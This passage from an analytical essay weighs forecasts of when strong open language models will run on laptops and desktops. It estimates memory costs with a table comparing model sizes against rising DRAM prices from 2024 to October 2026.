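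Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is more cautious, expecting a model as capable as the open model GLM 5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 is weaker than Fable 5, scoring 46.2 against 70.0 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, according to figures quoted in Unsloth's guide to K3. Osman therefore allows more time for a lower target, and by Epoch AI's estimate small models should reach it sooner than he expects.

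Pateder calls his dates conservative because they assume no progress in laptops. He bases them on the memory that $1,000 and $5,000 buy today. That assumption is cautious in most years, but memory prices are rising, so a buyer may get less for the same money in 2027 than in 2026. Models could still improve enough to make his dates right for people who already own a suitable laptop.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* predicts an index score of about 75 on a 128 GB MacBook by May 2027, based on a doubling every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is wrong, because at that rate a score of 47 would grow to about 102 in a year, above the maximum of 100. A straight line through the first and last points gives about 66. Scores can't keep doubling on an index with a maximum, so the forecast is better read as a guess that progress will continue.

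The boldest prediction in the same posts, probably a joke, is that a Raspberry Pi will run Mythos-level open models by 2027. Geerling's 14-billion-parameter model ran at 1.2 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5. At that speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour, even if a model that small were as capable as Mythos.

### Measuring the direction

The cost of the memory for a given purpose is the product of two quantities:

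cost of memory = gigabytes needed × price per gigabyte

The first falls as models improve at a given size, and the second has been rising. The table applies this to three purposes, using the price of the 64 GB kit, which was $2.78 per gigabyte in 2024, $2.88 in 2025 and $19.45 in October 2026. Except in the last row, the models come from Epoch AI's data, jhammant and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

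| Purpose | Earlier model | Cost of its memory then | Later model | Cost of its memory in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 71 on MMLU-Pro | Qwen 2.5 72B (2024), 43 GB | $120 | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 4.9 GB | $95 |
| At least 33 on the Artificial Analysis index | gpt-oss-120b (2025), 63 GB | $180 | Qwen3.6 27B, 15 GB | $290 |
| A leading open model | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), 405 GB | $1,160 | Kimi K3, 1,510 GB | $29,400 |

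For the first purpose, the memory needed fell almost ninefold, slightly more than the price of memory rose. For the second, it fell fourfold, which was not enough to offset the price rise, although Qwen3.6 scores well above the target of 33 and a smaller model may reach it. For the third, both the memory needed and its price rose, and the cost increased 25-fold. These calculations cover only desktop memory, where a dense model like Qwen3.6 would run slowly, so they show the direction of costs better than the price of a usable machine.

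A proper record would repeat this calculation every few months with better data. Evaluators would need to test the compressed copies that people run, on questions the models' developers have not seen, and record how many tokens each model writes to get its score. They would also need prices for server memory, graphics cards and Macs, since the price of a desktop kit is a poor proxy for all three.

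Memory prices will probably do less than model improvements to lower the hardware floor in the near future. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that prices will rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would make memory 8 to 31% more expensive by the end of the year. If the memory needed for a fixed ability halves over the same period, its cost would still fall by a third or more. If a leading open model tripled in size again, the memory to hold it would cost more than three times as much. Memory prices would then have to fall by more than two-thirds to offset the increase.
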